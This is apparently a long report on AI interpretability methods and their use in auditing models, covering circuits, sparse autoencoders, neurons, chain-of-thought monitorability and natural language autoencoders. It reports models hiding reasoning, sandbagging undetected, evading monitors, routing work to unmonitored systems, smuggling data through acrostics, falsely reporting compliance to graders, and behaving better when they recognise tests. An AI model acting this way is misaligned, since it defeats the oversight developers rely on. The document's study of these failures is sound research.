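In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) repeated this case study on Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, using its neurons instead of learned features. They found small sets of neurons for individual steps, such as getting from a city to its state, and could change the model's answer by altering those neurons' activity. The account is more credible because two different methods gave a similar picture in two different models.

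But Anthropic's researchers said their graphs gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The cases they published were successes, and even in those, the graphs captured only part of what the model did. Most of the prompts were also short. An agent that works for hours and writes thousands of words would need a separate graph for each word.

### Measuring how much a circuit explains

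Arora and colleagues used two measures of how much of a behaviour a circuit accounts for. They tested grammatical agreement. After "The secretaries near the cars", the model should score "have" above "has", and m is the difference between the two scores. They disabled a neuron by setting its activation to its average over many inputs, which removes the information specific to this sentence.

faithfulness = [m(circuit only) − m(nothing)] / [m(full model) − m(nothing)]

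completeness = [m(all but the circuit) − m(nothing)] / [m(full model) − m(nothing)]

Here "circuit only" means that every unit outside the circuit is set to its average value, and "nothing" means that all units are set to their averages. A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1, because it can do the task alone, and a completeness of 0, because the rest of the model can't do the task without it. Suppose m is 4 for the full model, 0 for "nothing", 3.8 for the circuit only, and 1.2 for the model without the circuit. Faithfulness is then 0.95 and completeness is 0.3, so the circuit is enough for the task, but the rest of the model can also partly do it.

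They selected neurons using 300 pairs of sentences for each sentence type and tested them on 40 new pairs. About 200 of the model's roughly 459,000 neurons were enough for nearly perfect values on both measures. However, choosing between two verb forms is a much narrower behaviour than most that companies are accountable for.

These measures are also lenient. *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* favours continuing the search for complete explanations, but concedes that every existing technique scores zero on the strictest tests researchers can devise. One such test, causal scrubbing, checks whether a circuit is necessary and sufficient for a behaviour. Researchers therefore use weaker tests, which the article describes as a problem of incentives, since nobody wants to publish a paper full of bad results.

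### Problems with sparse autoencoders

An autoencoder never rebuilds the activations exactly. In the Claude 3 Sonnet work, the features explained at least 65% of the variation in the activations. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated that feeding the rebuilt activations back into a model at a single layer usually reduced its ability to predict the next word to that of a model trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. Building a circuit from autoencoder features requires doing this at several layers, which could reduce the model's accuracy further.

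Bushnaq based this estimate on general curves relating computing power to performance. Neel Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's interpretability team, replied that the right curve for a particular model is hard to find. Even so, papers usually report the rise in a model's prediction error, and a rise that looks small can mean losing much of what the model gained from training. Bushnaq notes that a rise from 1.5 to 2.0 is far worse than one from 4.5 to 5.0. By December 2025, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* described the reconstruction error as significant, with no sign of going away.

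For someone investigating a failure, the contents of the reconstruction error matter more than its size. The missing part may be harmless noise, or it may include the concept that led to the wrong decision. When an error term has a strong influence in an attribution graph, the investigator cannot trace that influence back any further.

The dictionary also depends on the random weights from which training starts. Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose trained autoencoders with 131,000 features on the same data from the same layer of Llama 3 8B, changing only these starting weights. In 2025 they reported that only about 30% of the features were shared between runs. Different dictionaries may divide the same activity in different but equally valid ways, so the other features aren't necessarily false. But two investigators could then give different accounts of the same decision without either making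 a mistake.

The size of the dictionary matters too. Arora and colleagues list two problems: splitting, where one feature in a small dictionary becomes several narrower ones in a larger dictionary, and absorption, where a general feature stays inactive because a more specific one activates in its place. For example, a feature labelled "bus" might be inactive on school buses because a "school bus" feature activates instead. An engineer who checked only the "bus" feature might conclude that the network had not detected a bus.

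Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) raise a more basic doubt in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*. They point out that sparse autoencoders, probes and even causal analyses can yield plausible explanations of networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. The title compares these results to a 2009 study in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people and, using the standard statistics of the time, found regions that seemed to respond to human emotions. Méloux and colleagues recommend treating an explanation as a statistical estimate with a stated uncertainty and comparing it with explicit alternatives. An investigator could, for instance, repeat the analysis on a copy of the network with random weights, as Adebayo and colleagues did with saliency maps.

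### The comparison with probes

Google DeepMind's team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders. They expected a classifier built from a few readable features to work better on unfamiliar inputs than an ordinary probe, because it would rely on the concept itself rather than accidental cues in the training data. In March 2025, they published a test of this idea on the task of detecting users' harmful intentions.

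A linear probe was nearly perfect, including on types of prompt that were not in its training data. A classifier that used the single best autoencoder feature could not fit the training examples. A classifier that used about 20 features fit the training examples and did well on similar new prompts, but it was clearly worse than the probe on unfamiliar ones, which was the opposite of what the team had predicted.

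One likely reason is that an autoencoder discards some of the activations before they reach the classifier, while a probe can use all of them. This result is evidence against using autoencoders to detect a known problem, but weaker evidence against using them to find unknown ones. The DeepMind team still considers them powerful for that purpose. Researchers have used them to extract a hidden goal from a model and to discover that models internally represent whether they can recall facts about a person or thing.

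The team also criticised itself for spending months trying to lower the reconstruction error for a given number of active features without knowing how low the error had to be or what lowering it would make possible. It decided to give autoencoders a lower priority because the field was investing more in them than their usefulness seemed to justify.

### The dispute over neurons

In October 2026, Cammarata argued that much of this effort was based on a mistake, in an essay he calls a working hypothesis. He is now at Goodfire, and he helped produce the classic evidence for superposition while at OpenAI.

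Cammarata's first target is InceptionV1. *Media Monitor* (2026), describing an MIT Technology Review article, reports that the cat-and-car neuron responded to a V shape that cats and cars share. In 2019, Cammarata and Chris Olah also found a car feature that seemed to spread into several unrelated dog neurons, as if the network were storing it there for later use. Cammarata now says that no later neuron reads that combination and that, as far as he knows, nobody has published a second circuit of this kind.

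He also retrained the model with later improvements to the architecture, keeping the size and training data the same. The share of last-layer neurons that were easy to interpret rose from almost none to 99–100%. He then trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. Neurons in the smallest versions covered broader concepts, such as cars in general, which larger versions divided among neurons for particular kinds of car. The superposition theory predicts that the smallest versions would instead be the most confusing, because a shortage of neurons would force them to combine unrelated concepts. This is the best evidence in the essay because it tests that prediction directly. However, it comes from an image classifier, and language models have to represent a much wider range of things.

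Estimates of how many neurons in language models are interpretable have risen sharply. In 2023, an Anthropic rater scored neurons in a small model from 0 to 14 for how interpretable they were, and the median neuron got 0. An OpenAI project that Cammarata started found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its loosest measure. Cammarata now estimates that about 90% of neurons in Qwen3-32B, an open Chinese model, have one main job when each neuron's positive and negative activity are counted separately. Another 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% remain unexplained.

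He attributes much of the remaining confusion to how neurons develop during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". The first and last seem unrelated to anyone who has not seen the middle step. He concedes that the percentages depend on what counts as one job and on how much weak activity the analyst includes.

A companion paper supplies more systematic tests. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. They switched off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations at each step, and the model's prediction error rose by 2.9%. An AI agent then wrote a short description of each neuron, which they tested in three ways:

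- A judge model used the description to predict whether a passage would activate the neuron, and was right 95% of the time when the alternatives were random text.
- The team switched a neuron off and put in values that a model had guessed from the description. This undid 73% of the damage that could be undone.
- A model used the description to write text that activated the neuron more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

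The second test is the most impressive because it measures whether the description is good enough to replace the neuron. The 95% is easier to achieve, since random text seldom resembles the text a neuron responds to. Google's cyberattack probes likewise did much worse on harmless security questions than on ordinary requests. The caution Bushnaq urged for autoencoders also applies to the 2.9%, because a model can lose substantial ability with only a small rise in prediction error. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons do have several unrelated roles.

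Jasmine Shone, a researcher in Anthropic's fellowship programme, and Lisa Dunlap of Anthropic reached a partly similar conclusion in November 2026. They considered three old objections to studying neurons: that neurons respond to unrelated inputs, that the meaning of their activations changes from layer to layer, and that each fact is spread across many neurons. They looked at what a neuron adds to the model's output as well as at what activates it. For example, one neuron in Llama 3.1 8B helps the model write "John". It is active for the author of the fourth Gospel and for a password-cracking program called John the Ripper, a combination that seems arbitrary if one looks only at the inputs.

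In the cases Shone and Dunlap sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. A neuron's contribution also kept roughly the same meaning across most layers. The third objection partly held, because changing a fact usually required altering many neurons, though most of them represented concepts related to that fact. Facts can therefore be read, but they are hard to remove by editing one place. Shone and Dunlap also found that steering a model's behaviour with neurons worked about as well as methods that require training.

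Other researchers are not persuaded that this amounts to understanding. Nanda thinks Cammarata uses the word "readable" too loosely, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* (2026). *Media Monitor* relays two more replies. Chris Potts of Stanford University considers the essay little more than a hunch and thinks the underlying problems are as hard as before. Jacob Hilton of the non-profit Alignment Research Center wrote that people understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of the leading models.

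Cammarata's 90% and Hilton's 0.01% can both be right, because they measure different things. A person can describe what activates most of the neurons in a model without being able to explain how hundreds of thousands of them combine to produce an answer. Knowing what activates the neurons helps in working that out, but isn't enough on its own.

testingthewaters praises Goodfire's work but notes that nobody outside the leading companies knows whether it applies to their models, whose architectures are secret. The post's main argument is that how hard a network is to interpret depends on the dataset. Researchers wanted to reverse-engineer networks partly because models do unexpected things in unfamiliar situations. A description that fits a neuron's activity on ordinary text may fail on just the strange inputs that lead to an incident.

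If Cammarata is right, engineers could skip the compute-intensive training of a dictionary, avoid its reconstruction errors and work with units that are the same for every investigator. Arora and colleagues have already found that, on their grammar task, neuron circuits were as small as those made from autoencoder features. Earlier comparisons had favoured autoencoders partly because researchers examined each layer's output, where the neurons' contributions are already mixed together. Examining the neurons before this mixing made the circuits about a hundred times smaller.

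### Why two leading teams changed direction

Google DeepMind's team announced in December 2025 that it had stopped aiming for complete reverse-engineering. The team listed several obstacles, including the persistent errors of autoencoders. Models now write long chains of reasoning, use tools and hold many-turn conversations, so the computation behind an action extends over thousands of runs of the network. Models also have backup routes, which make the results of interventions hard to interpret.

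The team was also impressed by how much people could do with partial understanding. Nanda opened *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk he gave the day after the announcement, with an example from Anthropic. Before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5, the company ran its usual tests for misbehaviour and found that the rate had dropped to 0%. The model had become better at recognising tests, and it behaved well when it recognised one. Anthropic researchers found a direction in the activations associated with this recognition and subtracted it while the tests ran. The rate of misbehaviour rose to about 8%.

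They had computed that direction from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and autoencoder features worked no better. Nobody fully understood how the model recognised tests, but without the intervention, Anthropic would have had a seriously misleading test result. The DeepMind team now recommends choosing a concrete task that stands in for a real safety problem and judging every method by whether it helps.

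Some readers of *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* objected. One argued that curiosity drives the most important discoveries, and that Newton and Darwin could not have planned theirs by asking what would be useful within ten years. The team had already said that more ambitious work might still succeed and that it was one bet among several. The team's case is strongest for people who have to deal with today's systems. A company that must decide next month whether to release a model can't wait for a general theory, even if that theory would eventually be more valuable.

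Anthropic's team took a similar step a year later. Its main goal had been to understand models fully by breaking them into interpretable parts. Lindsey wrote in December 2026 that the team now concentrates on work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and also studies models at other levels of description. Fully explaining the mechanisms had proved difficult, while methods that translate activations into text were advancing faster.

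The need had also become more urgent. Lindsey mentions AI systems, Claude among them, that carried out cyberattacks on real people and systems or tried to cover up forbidden actions. After such incidents, somebody has to find out why the model acted as it did and explain this to the public. Both teams still study networks' internals, and Anthropic continues some basic research. But at least for now, they no longer expect a complete explanation soon enough to base the care of deployed models on it.

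### Answering for one decision with a partial mechanism

Someone who has to answer for a single decision may not need a complete explanation of the network. Suppose a rejected loan applicant asks whether their postcode counted against them. If engineers find a group of neurons that represents the postcode, and setting those neurons to their average values turns the rejection into an approval, the bank has to answer yes. The engineers don't need to know what the rest of the network does, and an auditor with access to the model can repeat the experiment.

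A "no" is much harder to justify. If the engineers find no such neurons, the postcode may still have affected the decision through a part of the network they did not examine, an error term or a backup route. Before relying on a "no", an auditor should check the completeness measure, which shows how much of the decision remains when the known circuit is disabled. The auditor can also change the postcode on the form and run the model again. For a single input that people can easily alter, this simpler test may settle the question without interpretability.

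Knowing part of a mechanism is more useful when the suspected cause is hard to vary from outside the network. Anthropic's researchers could not make Claude Sonnet 4.5 believe that a test was real just by asking it to, so they changed its activations instead. Similarly, Waymo's recall filing left open whether its cars had failed to recognise a freeway construction zone or had prioritised other hazards. If engineers restored the missing recognition inside the network and the car then stayed out of the closed lanes, that would be good evidence for the first explanation. If recognition was already present and lowering the priority of other hazards kept the car out, the evidence would favour the second.

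Such a result would cover one car in one scene. Before using it to design a repair, the engineers would have to repeat the intervention on the other six cars and on construction zones new to the fleet.

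## Explanations in words: written reasoning and translated activations

Engineers need a hypothesis before they can test a mechanism inside a language model, and the model's own text is often the quickest place to find one. Most leading models write out their reasoning before they answer, and anyone with access to this chain of thought can read it without knowing anything about activations. Newer methods translate the activations themselves into sentences. Both kinds of text are easy to search, quote and show to a regulator. But readers can easily believe an explanation that is wrong, so researchers have had to work out when these texts are faithful to what the model computes.

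### How writing helps a model compute

A network has a fixed number of layers, so a single run can carry out only a limited number of sequential steps. Writing allows more steps, because every token the model writes becomes part of the input to later runs. A model multiplying 37 by 24 might write that 37 × 20 is 740 and that 37 × 4 is 148. It then only has to add two numbers that are already in the text.

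A researcher can test whether the model uses these steps by altering one and letting the model continue. If the researcher changes 148 to 158 and the model answers 898, the answer depended on the written step. If the model still answers 888, it either corrected the error or got the answer without using that step.

A model's written reasoning may not describe how it reached its answer, and an inaccurate account can look just as careful as an accurate one. Developers reward reasoning models mainly for good results, which a model can achieve without explaining accurately how it got them. The model may settle on an answer inside the network before it writes the first word, then write reasoning that only justifies that answer. It may also use information that it never mentions.

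### The hint test

Researchers measure such omissions with a simple experiment:

1. They give a model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. They ask the question again with a hint added, such as a remark that a professor thinks the answer is C.
3. They pick out the cases in which the answer changes to C.
4. They check whether the reasoning in those cases mentions the hint.

If the answer changes to C on 40 questions and the reasoning mentions the hint on 10 of them, the hint's influence is disclosed 25% of the time. Researchers have to allow for chance, since a model may give a different answer the second time even without the hint.

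Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic used this test in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). On average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hints it had used 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1 39%. Both models are now old, but the experiment showed that written reasoning can leave out what decided the answer.

Scott Emmons and colleagues at Google DeepMind replied in *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (2025) that a model can follow a simple hint without writing anything down. When they made the task of misbehaving hard enough that a model had to work through it in writing, the reasoning revealed the misbehaviour. Models could learn to hide their intentions, but only with substantial help, such as detailed strategies written by people.

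How useful written reasoning is for looking after a deployed model depends on the fault. A model carrying out a long cyberattack probably has to write down much of its plan, but a model can mark down a loan applicant because of a postcode without mentioning it. A bank therefore cannot show that its model ignored the postcode by producing reasoning that never mentions it.

### Measuring monitorability

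Monitorability is how well someone can detect problems by reading a model's outputs and written reasoning. It is a weaker requirement than faithfulness, since an incomplete account may still contain enough for a reader to notice a problem.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes how the company measured the monitorability of Astra, which it released that September. Astra performs a task, and a second model, GPT-5.6 Sol, serves as the monitor by answering a question about what Astra did. The testers know the right answer. Some questions are versions of the hint test. Others are about which steps Astra took on a problem with few valid solutions, or whether it cheated on a coding task.

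In its basic form, the score is the share of real cases the monitor catches multiplied by the share of innocent cases it clears. A monitor that catches 80% and clears 90% scores 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72, and one that raises an alarm every time scores 1 × 0 = 0.

| What the monitor can read, besides the task | GPT-6 Astra compared with GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|
| Written reasoning | Less monitorable at most lengths, with a narrower gap when the reasoning is long |
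| Actions and final answers | More monitorable |
| Reasoning, actions and answers | Less monitorable at most lengths |

Most of the decline occurs because Astra writes less, and sometimes almost nothing, so the monitor has less evidence. On several tests, the gap largely closed when OpenAI compared pieces of reasoning of similar length.

On two tests it did not. In one, adding a patient's opinion to health questions shifted Astra's answers, but its reasoning presented them as independent conclusions. Yet Astra's final answers acknowledged the opinion more often than Sol's did, so readers could learn something from the answers that was missing from the reasoning. Astra and Sol also differed in wording. On some impossible coding tasks, Sol tended to write openly that it was bypassing a constraint, while Astra described the same kind of workaround as ordinary code cleanup.

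The improvement in the second row of the table is less reassuring than it looks. In one test, both models smuggled confidential figures into a document, and Astra scored better because it hid them less well. Sol used acrostics and image data, while Astra used conspicuous blocks of encoded text.

### Control over the reasoning, and doing without it

OpenAI also tested how well Astra can control its reasoning on request by adding instructions to exam questions, such as to avoid certain words or to reason only in lower case. Among chains of thought between 750 and 1,250 tokens long, Astra complied in 60.9% of cases, compared with 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 1.7% for the older GPT-5.5 Thinking. When told to think about anything except the history question it was answering, Astra described sunlight on a wooden desk in its reasoning and then answered correctly.

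A model that can do this on request might also do it to avoid detection. When the testers told Astra to underperform on purpose, it did so without alerting monitors designed to catch this. In another test, they asked it to sabotage a copy of OpenAI's systems while doing a genuine coding job. Astra was much better than Sol at getting past a monitor that had access only to its reasoning. A sensitive monitor that also had access to its actions caught nearly every attempt, although in one case Astra routed requests to an unmonitored system and passed this off as a permitted experiment.

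OpenAI found no sign that Astra can hide necessary reasoning inside unrelated text. Presumably the description of the desk was filler, and the network answered the question without written steps. If so, Emmons and colleagues are still right that a task that requires written reasoning leaves evidence. But fewer tasks now require it. Tests by the UK's AI Security Institute suggest that the length of task Astra can complete without written reasoning may have grown about tenfold. OpenAI doesn't plan to offer a setting that turns the reasoning off, but Astra can still write very little.

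The trend extends beyond one company. Lindsey reported that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) describes Claude Fable 5.2, the generally available version, as the same underlying model with stricter safeguards, so the change affects ordinary users too.

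OpenAI released Astra despite these findings because its tests suggest that Astra respects safety restrictions better than Sol. In a simulation of 54,218 coding tasks from its own staff, a monitor flagged serious misbehaviour in 34 of Astra's attempts and 73 of Sol's. Fewer flags could mean that Astra misbehaves less, or that its misbehaviour is harder for a monitor to recognise. OpenAI's finding that highly destructive actions are usually visible without the reasoning supports the first explanation for the worst cases. It is weaker evidence for subtle cases, such as deliberately poor work that looks like an honest mistake. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) concludes that developers need ways to audit models beyond reading the chain of thought.

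### How a natural language autoencoder works

One such method appeared in May 2026. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained copies of a language model to put its activations into words. A sparse autoencoder compresses an activation into a few numbered features, which somebody then has to label. A natural language autoencoder compresses it into a short text. It works in four steps:

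1. The researchers run the model they want to study, called the target, on a text and record the activation h at one token and one layer, often about two-thirds of the way through the network.
2. A second model, the verbalizer, receives h in place of one token in a fixed prompt that asks for a description. It writes a text z of up to about 500 tokens.
3. A third model, the reconstructor, reads only z and computes an estimate ĥ of the original activation.
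4. The training algorithm calculates the squared error |h − ĥ|² and adjusts both models to reduce it.

The two models need different kinds of training. The reconstructor produces numbers, so the algorithm can calculate how each weight affects the error and adjust the weights directly. This doesn't work for the verbalizer, because no gradient passes through a choice of words. The algorithm instead trains it with reinforcement learning, which tries out texts and makes the successful ones more likely. In the versions for open models, the verbalizer writes several descriptions of the same activation, and the algorithm reinforces those that lead to the smallest errors.

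Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report the result as the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − (average error) / (average error when always guessing the mean activation)

If guessing the mean gives an error of 0.5 and the autoencoder's error is 0.15, the fraction of variance explained (FVE) is 1 − 0.15/0.5 = 0.7. The autoencoders for three Claude models reached FVEs between 0.6 and 0.8.

An untrained verbalizer writes nonsense because it has never been trained on input in which an activation takes the place of a word. The researchers therefore first had Claude Opus 4.5 read unfinished passages and describe what a language model would be "thinking about" where each one stopped. They then trained the verbalizer to produce these descriptions from the matching activations, and the reconstructor to produce the activations from the descriptions. This training alone gave an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4.

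At that stage, the verbalizer resembles the text generator that Jacovi and Goldberg warned about, which learns to give plausible reasons from examples that somebody else wrote. The finished method differs because the reconstructor ties the text to the activation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that Opus 4.5's guesses introduce unknown biases, which they did not study carefully.

### How a false text can give a small error

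Training rewards explanations from which the reconstructor can recover the activation, whether or not the explanations are true. Suppose an activation has only two numbers, (0.8, 0.6), and comes from a passage about a bus that has stopped with its lights flashing. The passage doesn't mention a school or a city.

| What the verbalizer writes | Rebuilt activation | Squared error |
|---|---|---|
| A bus has stopped with its lights flashing | (0.7, 0.6) | 0.01 |
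| A bus has stopped outside a school in Austin with its lights flashing | (0.8, 0.5) | 0.01 |
| Seven blue lamps | (0.8, 0.6) | 0 |

The description with the invented school gets the same reward as the true one. "Seven blue lamps" gets the highest reward because, in this example, the verbalizer and the reconstructor have developed a private code.

Such codes are a real possibility. In early experiments that skipped the training on Opus 4.5's descriptions, some verbalizers began writing garbled text while the FVE kept rising. To check the finished versions for hidden codes, the researchers paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their parts and translated them into French before passing them to the reconstructor. The FVE fell only slightly, so the reconstructor relied mostly on ordinary meaning.

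The verbalizer often invents details. Given a text about Korean historical records, it named a chronicle that the text did not mention. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had another model, Claude Haiku 4.5, extract the checkable statements from many descriptions and compare them with the original texts. Statements about a text's general theme were true more often than those about names or quotations, and most false statements were related to the text's subject. The rate of false statements stayed roughly level throughout training, even as the FVE improved.

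Two patterns help to separate true statements from false ones. A statement that recurs in the descriptions of several neighbouring tokens is more likely to be true. On average, deleting a true statement also increases the reconstruction error more than deleting a false one, but this difference is too noisy to show whether any single statement is true.

These checks concern statements about the input, which anyone can compare with the original text. An investigator usually cares more about statements such as "the model suspects a trick", and there is no text to compare those with. The verbalizer is a capable language model, so it could infer a plausible thought that the target never had. Its description may also leave out something important, since an FVE of 0.7 means 30% of the variation is missing.

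### Editing the description

To get causal evidence, the researchers edited a description and observed the effect on the target model. They gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". Before the model began the second line, the verbalizer's text already mentioned a rabbit, which suggested that the model had chosen its rhyme. They replaced the rabbit with a mouse and the carrots with cheese in the description, ran the old and new versions through the reconstructor, and added the difference between the results to the model's activation. With a large enough change, the model stopped using "rabbit" as its rhyme and most often used "mouse" or "house" instead.

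This worked only about half the time, and some of the lines were odd. Replacing the activation outright with the one rebuilt from the edited text did not change the rhyme. The description therefore captured something the model used, but the rebuilt activation could not fully replace the original. The edited text also contained the word "mouse", so the change might only have made the model more likely to write about mice.

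Another experiment avoids that problem. A system prompt indicated that even numbers would earn a reward, while the user asked for an odd one. Opus 4.6 almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. When the researchers edited the description so that even numbers brought a penalty, the model gave odd numbers much more often. Because the edit did not contain the desired answer, this is better evidence that the description reflected how the model represented its situation. The setting is fragile, however, and the original behaviour did not appear when the researchers tried it through Anthropic's public service.

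### What the audit of Claude Opus 4.6 found

Anthropic used the method before it released Claude Opus 4.6. Early versions of the model had sometimes answered English messages in Russian, Arabic or another language. In one such conversation, the verbalizer's descriptions referred to Russian well before the first plausible clue, the word "vodka". When the researchers changed the drink to champagne, the model still answered in Russian. In all five conversations they examined, each involving a different language, the descriptions mentioned the language of the eventual reply long before the model switched to it, and hardly ever mentioned other foreign languages.

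This suggested that the model had learned to guess a user's "real" native language. The researchers suspected that the cause was training examples in which somebody had translated the question into English but not the answer, and they later found such examples. This is the audit's most useful result for anyone maintaining a model, because the descriptions pointed to a cause that engineers could confirm in the data and remove. The descriptions could be useful in this way without every sentence in them being true.

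In another case, the researchers asked Opus 4.6 to work out a simple sum, whose answer was 491, using a calculation tool they had rigged to return 492. The model reported 491 and did not mention the discrepancy. According to the descriptions, it had worked out the answer before it called the tool. An attribution graph, the kind of circuit map described earlier, supported this account. Features for a number ending in 91 were active from the start and outweighed those for the tool's result.

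The descriptions also referred to deception, but only at the token where the model gave its answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues conclude that the model registered the mismatch and had not planned to deceive. This conclusion is less secure, because the graph confirms where the number came from but provides little evidence about intention. The distinction matters for fixing the fault, since a model that relies too heavily on its own arithmetic needs different training from one that conceals what its tools return.

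The method later revealed a more worrying case in an audit of Claude Mythos Preview. The model was told not to use macros, which are shortcuts in a program, but it used one and added a line to its script saying it had not. Its written output contained no explanation, but the verbalizer's text described the line as a way to mislead whoever graded the task.

### Unspoken awareness of tests

Developers test models before release to predict how they will behave in use. The prediction fails if a model recognises the test and behaves better because of it. Anthropic had already found this problem in Claude Sonnet 4.5, which behaved worse when researchers suppressed its recognition of tests.

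Models often write down their suspicion that they are being tested. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deception, found that GPT-6 Astra did so in 41.1% of samples at its second-highest reasoning setting and 50.6% at the highest, according to OpenAI. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it observed were not substantial evidence for or against Astra's alignment. A model that recognises a test without writing this down is harder to deal with, because its good behaviour looks like ordinary good behaviour.

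In one of Anthropic's tests, a model learns that an engineer who plans to shut it down is having an affair, which the model could use to blackmail him. In one run, Opus 4.6 declined to blackmail the engineer and did not mention any suspicion, but the verbalizer's text for that run included the phrase "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

To measure how often this happens, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took 50 random tokens from each response and had a grading model check the descriptions for signs that the target recognised a test. They counted a response if at least one description showed such signs. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports signs of awareness in 16% of runs in a test of destructive actions while coding, although the model never expressed suspicion in writing. The figure was 26% on SWE-bench Verified, a widely used set of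 programming problems, and under 1% in ordinary conversations from users who had allowed Anthropic to train on their data.

The last figure is needed to interpret the others. If the method wrongly flagged one description in a thousand, checking 50 descriptions per response would wrongly flag about 5% of responses. In another comparison, it flagged 2 of 50 real coding sessions (4%), and both were conversations about designing tests. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues treated that 4% as approximate background noise. Ten of the 16 tests they examined exceeded 5%, and in seven of those ten the model wrote nothing about being in a test.

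The researchers couldn't directly check what Opus 4.6 believed, so they tested whether the measurements moved as expected when they changed the situation. They made test questions more realistic, for example by turning a chemistry exam question into a message from someone in a laboratory. On all 11 tests they altered, measured awareness fell or stayed the same, though some of the differences were small enough to be due to chance. Adding a direction associated with tests to the model's activations raised measured awareness on all six tests they tried, and subtracting it had the opposite effect.

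This is good evidence that the method can compare one test with another, but the percentages are not the probability that the model believes it is being tested. On the blackmail test, the method found less awareness than the model openly expressed, partly because a random sample of 50 tokens can miss a short remark in a response of several thousand. Even descriptions of tokens right next to such a remark often failed to mention it. Recognising a test may also be harmless, since a model that knows the format of SWE-bench has no obvious reason to write different code.

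A clean test result is weaker evidence when the model's measured awareness of being tested is high. The people responsible for the model should then make the test more realistic or suppress the awareness, and run the test again. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) acknowledges that awareness of tests may still be more common than the company believes.

### An audit with a known answer

Because auditors don't know in advance what problems a real model has, researchers also test their tools on models in which they have planted a problem. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 from an earlier study. Researchers in that study had first trained it on documents about a fictional Oxford paper that listed 52 supposed biases of reward models, the programs that score answers during training. They then trained it to exploit 47 of these biases and to conceal that it was doing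 so. For example, it added chocolate to recipes.

An AI agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6 investigated the model. It won if it discovered the common cause, which was that the model knew about the biases and was exploiting them. Anthropic reports that agents without access to the training data won between 12% and 15% of the time with a natural language autoencoder, and less than 3% of the time without one, even when they had other interpretability tools. In a typical win, the agent got the model to produce a recipe with chocolate, read the descriptions of the model's activations and found a reference to known biases of reward models.

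The improvement is large, but the agents still failed in at least 85% of attempts. They also did not find significantly more of the odd habits, so the descriptions mainly helped them connect habits they had already noticed. When the agents could search the right part of the training data, that worked very well, because it contained the invented paper. The descriptions are therefore most useful when an auditor cannot see the data or when no single document explains the fault.

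The choice of layer also mattered. Autoencoder explanations of a layer just before the middle of the network revealed the connection to reward models. Explanations of a layer two-thirds of the way through mentioned specific biases but not what linked them. The researchers knew which layer to use from earlier work on the same model. An investigator facing a new fault would have no such guide, and might read the wrong layer and conclude that there was nothing to find.

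### Activation oracles and the Jacobian lens

An activation oracle is a language model that reads another model's activations and answers questions about them, such as whether the model suspects it is being tested. Anthropic published its work on the method in December 2025. Developers train an oracle on questions whose answers they already know. For instance, they tell a model to steer a conversation towards quantum physics, record its activations during the conversation, and train the oracle to name the topic.

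An oracle is convenient for an investigator who already has a specific suspicion, but the question can suggest the answer. If someone asks whether a model took the user to be Russian, an oracle might just guess yes. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained their own oracles, rewording a question changed the scores by up to 10%. Asked about a response on electronic locks, one oracle gave an irrelevant explanation about memorable brand names. The researchers used a minimal training recipe with one narrow dataset, so better-trained oracles may do better. A natural language autoencoder needs no question, so if its output mentions Russian, that is stronger evidence than an oracle's yes.

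The Jacobian lens, which Anthropic introduced in 2026, translates activations into words without a second language model. It multiplies an activation by a fixed table of numbers for that layer, producing a list of words that indicate the concepts the model is representing. The table is an average of many Jacobians, which are tables of gradients that record how small changes in an activation affect later results. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe an improved version, the J++ lens. Because some positions in a text give very noisy gradients, they sort activations into groups, calculate a table for each group and largely discard the groups that give poor results. In their early tests, the new lens more reliably revealed the intermediate concepts a model uses in its reasoning.

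Multiplication leaves much less room for fabrication than a language model does, but a list of words conveys less than a sentence. "Russian" might appear on the list because the user mentioned Russia, because the model took the user for a Russian speaker, or because it was about to write in Russian. An investigator could use the lens to check whether a concept from a verbalizer's description was present, then intervene on the activation to find out what effect the concept had.

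### Monitors in production

A natural language autoencoder needs a lot of compute, which limits how a company can use it on live traffic. Describing one activation takes up to about 500 tokens, so describing every token of a 10,000-token conversation could take about 5 million. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to cover every token of anything longer. A company could use a probe that needs little compute to pick out suspicious passages and translate only those, but it would miss any the probe didn't flag.

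Nevertheless, Lindsey wrote in December 2026 that tools that translate activations into text are forming the basis of monitors Anthropic runs in production. The team does not yet consider these tools reliable enough to be a main line of defence.

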